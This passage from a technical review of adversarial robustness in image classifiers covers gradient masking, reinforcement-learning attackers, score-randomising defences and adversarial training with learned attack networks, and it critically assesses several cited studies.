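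Generators are not inherently better than other attacks against denoisers, however. OPS, which uses no generator, did slightly better than LTP on HGD. The generator ADA succeeded on just 1.4% of images there, though it averaged 82.0% on the same three undefended networks. A tester who has the weights can also treat the denoiser and classifier as a single network and run PGD through both.

Targeted attacks test the defences more cleanly, because ordinary classification errors hardly inflate their success rates. OPS reached the chosen class on 45.2% of images against the adversarially trained classifier, compared with 19.7% to 27.3% against the three unseen convolutional networks without defences. No targeted generator came close to that 45.2% rate. The strongest evidence that these defended classifiers still have weaknesses therefore comes from per-input attacks.

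### Gradient masking

A defender can hide a classifier's gradient without removing its weakness, just by scaling up its scores. The linear classifier from the first section gave the input $(0.5, 0.4, 0.6)$ a score of 0.3, and FGSM changed the prediction by moving the input to $(0.4, 0.5, 0.5)$. If the defender multiplies every score by 1,000, all the predictions stay the same, so the second input still fools the classifier. But the clean input's score is now 300, and the probability of its true class differs from one by about $10^{-130}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that difference to zero, so the computed loss and gradient are exactly zero. FGSM then takes the sign of zero and returns the clean input.

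The classifier is no more robust than before, since the same perturbation moves the score from 300 to −50. An attacker using Square Attack would see that lowering the first feature by 0.1 cuts the raw score from 300 to 100. Even an attacker who sees only labels could try all eight combinations of signs and find the one that works.

An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. So if a black-box attack clearly beats PGD, which uses the weights, on the same images and perturbation budget, something is wrong with the PGD run, often because of gradient masking. A black-box attack that fails to beat PGD doesn't show that the PGD run was sound, because the black-box attack may have had too few queries.

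Krone and colleagues ran a small test of RIBA, their per-image reinforcement-learning attack, on an adversarially trained WideResNet-82-8, one of the top CIFAR-10 models on the public robustness ranking RobustBench. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 correctly classified images. PGD, with up to 10,000 steps, also succeeded on 18, and FGSM on 13. RIBA's successes took 1,117 queries on average, ten times as many as on the undefended ResNet-18, where it never failed.

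The tie gives no sign of gradient masking. But with 100 images, a success rate of 18% could reflect a true rate from about 12% to 27%. The paper also does not report whether the two attacks fooled the same images. If they fooled different ones, running both would reveal more errors than running either alone. Square Attack was not included in the comparison, so we cannot conclude from it that the reinforcement-learning part of RIBA mattered.

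### A classifier that only looked robust

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) shows how large the effect of masking can be. The study used reinforcement learning to train the classifier instead of the attacker. Half the time, the classifier picks a class at random according to its output probabilities; otherwise it picks uniformly at random. It earns a reward of one if the class is right.

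They compared a six-layer convolutional network trained this way on CIFAR-10 with the same network after ordinary training. The accuracy left, in per cent, was:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| PGD under $L_2$, budget 7.0 | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD under $L_\infty$, budget 8/255 | 13.4 | 15.8 |
| Perturbations transferred from the ordinary network | 5.8 | 8.3 |
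| Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size | 15.4 | 16.7 |

Only the $L_2$ attack finds a large difference, and the tests at other budgets prove that this attack misses adversarial examples within its own budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, any perturbation within 16/255 under $L_\infty$ has an $L_2$ length of at most 3.48, so an $L_2$ budget of 3.5 permits it. PGD under $L_\infty$ at 16/255 reduced the reinforcement-learning classifier's accuracy to 4.2%. Its true robust accuracy under the $L_2$ budget of 3.5 is therefore at most 4.2%, but PGD under $L_2$ estimated it at 65.5%.

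The slow fall in accuracy is a second warning sign. Raising the $L_2$ budget from 0.5 to 7.0 lowered accuracy only from 71.2% to 55.8%. A budget of 7.0 could change every value in the image by 32 brightness levels out of 255, and a working attack of that size should reduce accuracy to almost zero. Plotting accuracy against budget up to very large values is an easy way to catch this problem.

Zou and colleagues traced the failure to the gradients. During the attack, successive gradients on the ordinary network pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-learning network, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. Its gradients were also about six times smaller, but that alone should not stop PGD, which rescales each $L_2$ step to a fixed length. The step length of 0.3 may have been too long for this network.

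Unstable gradients have been described as a defence that makes attacks harder. They add little difficulty, since an attacker can switch to the $L_\infty$ version of the attack, to Auto-PGD or to perturbations made on another network. A tester should not count them as evidence that the classifier is robust.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more durable gain. Under AutoAttack, a standard series of attacks that includes Auto-PGD and Square Attack, the combined classifier was 32.4% accurate, compared with 19.6% for ordinary adversarial training. Masking cannot easily explain this lead, which also held against transferred perturbations. But the reinforcement-learning networks were trained for 2,000 epochs and the ordinary ones for 100. If the adversarially trained versions were trained for the same numbers of epochs, the combined classifier was trained on about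 twenty times as many perturbed images, and this longer training could account for part of its lead.

### Hiding the scores from a learning agent

A defender can also corrupt the information that black-box attacks use. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (Bakos, Madani and Davoudi, 2024) tested a defence that reports the predicted class and its confidence correctly but replaces the confidences of all other classes with random numbers. Legitimate users still get the right answer, but an attacker can no longer see which wrong class is gaining confidence.

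Their attacker was a PPO agent that changed up to 32 pixels, one at a time, in 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs. It lost one point for each change, gained ten for fooling the classifier and lost ten for failing. They trained separate agents that received the randomised confidences, all the true confidences, only the top true confidence, or only the label.

Giving the agent more information helped mainly early in training. By the end, success rates under all four conditions were within one or two percentage points of each other on each classifier, at about 74% on ResNet-18, 83% on DenseNet-121 and 73% on MobileNetV2.

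This makes sense because the reward depends only on whether the label changes. The agent observes the random numbers, but they don't affect its reward, and it can learn to ignore them. Like gradient masking, the defence hides information about harmful perturbations but doesn't eliminate any of those perturbations. It would hinder an attack such as Square Attack more, because that attack's margin uses the highest score among the wrong classes, though the attack could track the top confidence instead.

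Bakos and colleagues go further and conclude that noise can help the attacker. On one class of sign, the agent facing MobileNetV2 did 16 to 17 points better with randomised confidences than with true ones, and up to 30 points better than with labels alone. But randomised confidences were clearly best for the attacker in only four of the 43 classes on MobileNetV2, two on ResNet-18 and one on DenseNet-121. With so many classes and a fixed random seed, a few large gaps could arise by chance. Repeating the training with other seeds would show whether these did.

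The success rates also cover the agent's whole training period, including its early failures, so they do not measure the finished agent's performance on new images. The study does not compare the agent with random pixel changes either. It is good evidence that random confidences do not stop a persistent attacker, but it does not show that the attacker needs reinforcement learning.

### Training a classifier against a learned attacker

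Adversarial training seems an ideal use for a trained attacker. Training on 50,000 images for 100 epochs takes five million perturbations, far more than any test requires, and PGD needs a separate search for each one. The classifier changes only slightly with each update, so an attack network can be updated alongside it instead of being retrained from scratch.

An early version was the Generative Adversarial Trainer by Lee and colleagues, which replaces FGSM's sign rule with a generator, according to *Robustness-via-Synthesis*. Another reason to try generators, according to the same paper, is that multi-step gradient attacks tend to produce perturbations that lack diversity.

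Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, set out the method most fully. They put one attack network $g_\phi$ in place of the inner maximum:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + g_\phi(x_i, \nabla_x L)),\, y_i\big)$$

The simplest attack network sees only the image, like AdvGAN's generator. A better-informed one also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss, and training with it works as follows:

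1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each clean image in a batch.
2. Feed the images and gradients to the attack network, which keeps its perturbations within the budget with a scaled tanh, as NAG does.
3. Run the perturbed images through the classifier and compute the loss.
4. Change the attack network's weights to raise this loss and the classifier's weights to lower it.

A third version applies the same attack network twice, with a fresh gradient in between, to imitate two steps of PGD.

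Ten-step PGD takes eleven forward and backward passes through the classifier, ten to build the perturbations and one to update the weights. The attack network that takes gradients as input reduces this to two passes, one to compute those gradients and one to update both networks, if the two updates share a backward pass. Running and training the attack network also takes compute.

Jiang and colleagues report that their method beats PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in robust accuracy and computing time. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) reports a similar gain in robustness from a recurrent network that learns to perform the inner maximization. The network works in both standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

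Both of these are closer to a learned version of PGD than to a replacement for gradients, and neither is a generator in AdvGAN's sense. The recurrent network replaces PGD's update rule, and the attack networks that Jiang and colleagues give more information still require the classifier's gradient for every image.

### Why PGD training remained the usual choice

A classifier can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by moving to a state where the current attack network performs badly. Suppose the classifier can rely mainly on texture or mainly on outlines, and the attack network has learned to disturb only texture. The classifier shifts to outlines and its loss drops, although a new attack on outlines would succeed. The attack network then learns to disturb outlines, the classifier shifts back to texture, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. The training loss is low for much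 of this cycle, even though the classifier never becomes robust.

Jiang and colleagues warn that poor hand-designed attacks can cause cycles of this kind, because a perturbation far from the true maximum can push the classifier's weights in the wrong direction. A learned attacker that lags behind the classifier has the same problem. PGD cannot lag because it starts afresh against the classifier's current weights, and a designer who suspects it is too weak can add steps.

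Simple attacks carry a related risk, label leaking, which Jiang and colleagues mention for FGSM. When FGSM uses the true label to build its perturbation, the classifier can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation and so do well on FGSM images without becoming robust. A generator that gives each image one fixed perturbation could also leak labels. The attack network in *Machine vs Machine* (2017), an early defence of this type, receives the label as an input to make its training easier.

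For these reasons, a classifier's results against the attacker it trained with are very weak evidence of its robustness. *Machine vs Machine* reports error rates under both FGSM and an attack network aimed at the classifier under test. This is the right approach, although FGSM is too weak by today's standards. A tester should use PGD with restarts and Square Attack, and train a new attack network against the finished classifier.

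Generators have also helped in defenses that use PGD to make the perturbations. Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, found that an adversarially trained classifier resists attacks much better on its training images than on new ones. They therefore trained a GAN together with the classifier to supply extra images. The classifier is also the GAN's discriminator, so it learns both to classify images and to tell real ones from generated ones. PGD perturbs the real images before the classifier sees them. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this raised accuracy under a strong attack to 36.4%, from 29.6% with plain adversarial training. The gain is not evidence that learned attackers improve defenses, because the generator makes new images rather than perturbations.

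*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a GAN to clean images before classification. The GAN learns what unperturbed images look like. For each input, the defence searches for the closest image the GAN can produce and passes that to the classifier, in the hope of removing the perturbation. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* points out that the evidence covers only FGSM and one optimisation-based attack, so it is unclear how well the defence works against other multi-step attacks.

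The search step also makes it hard to compute a gradient through the whole defence, so a failed PGD attack would be weak evidence that the defence is robust. Perturbations from a latent-space search are a more natural test, because an image from a similar GAN is already close to something the defender's GAN can produce, and the cleaning step would probably leave it almost unchanged.

For images, the alternative to a learned attacker is a gradient attack, which needs no training, adapts immediately and is easy to strengthen. Designers mostly kept to gradient attacks. Zou and colleagues, for example, still used FGSM and TRADES for adversarial training in their 2026 study. Learned attackers compare better on programs, where gradients are a poor guide to which changes are possible. Hardening Android malware detectors with REPLICANT's agent protected them better than hardening them with a per-input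 attack.
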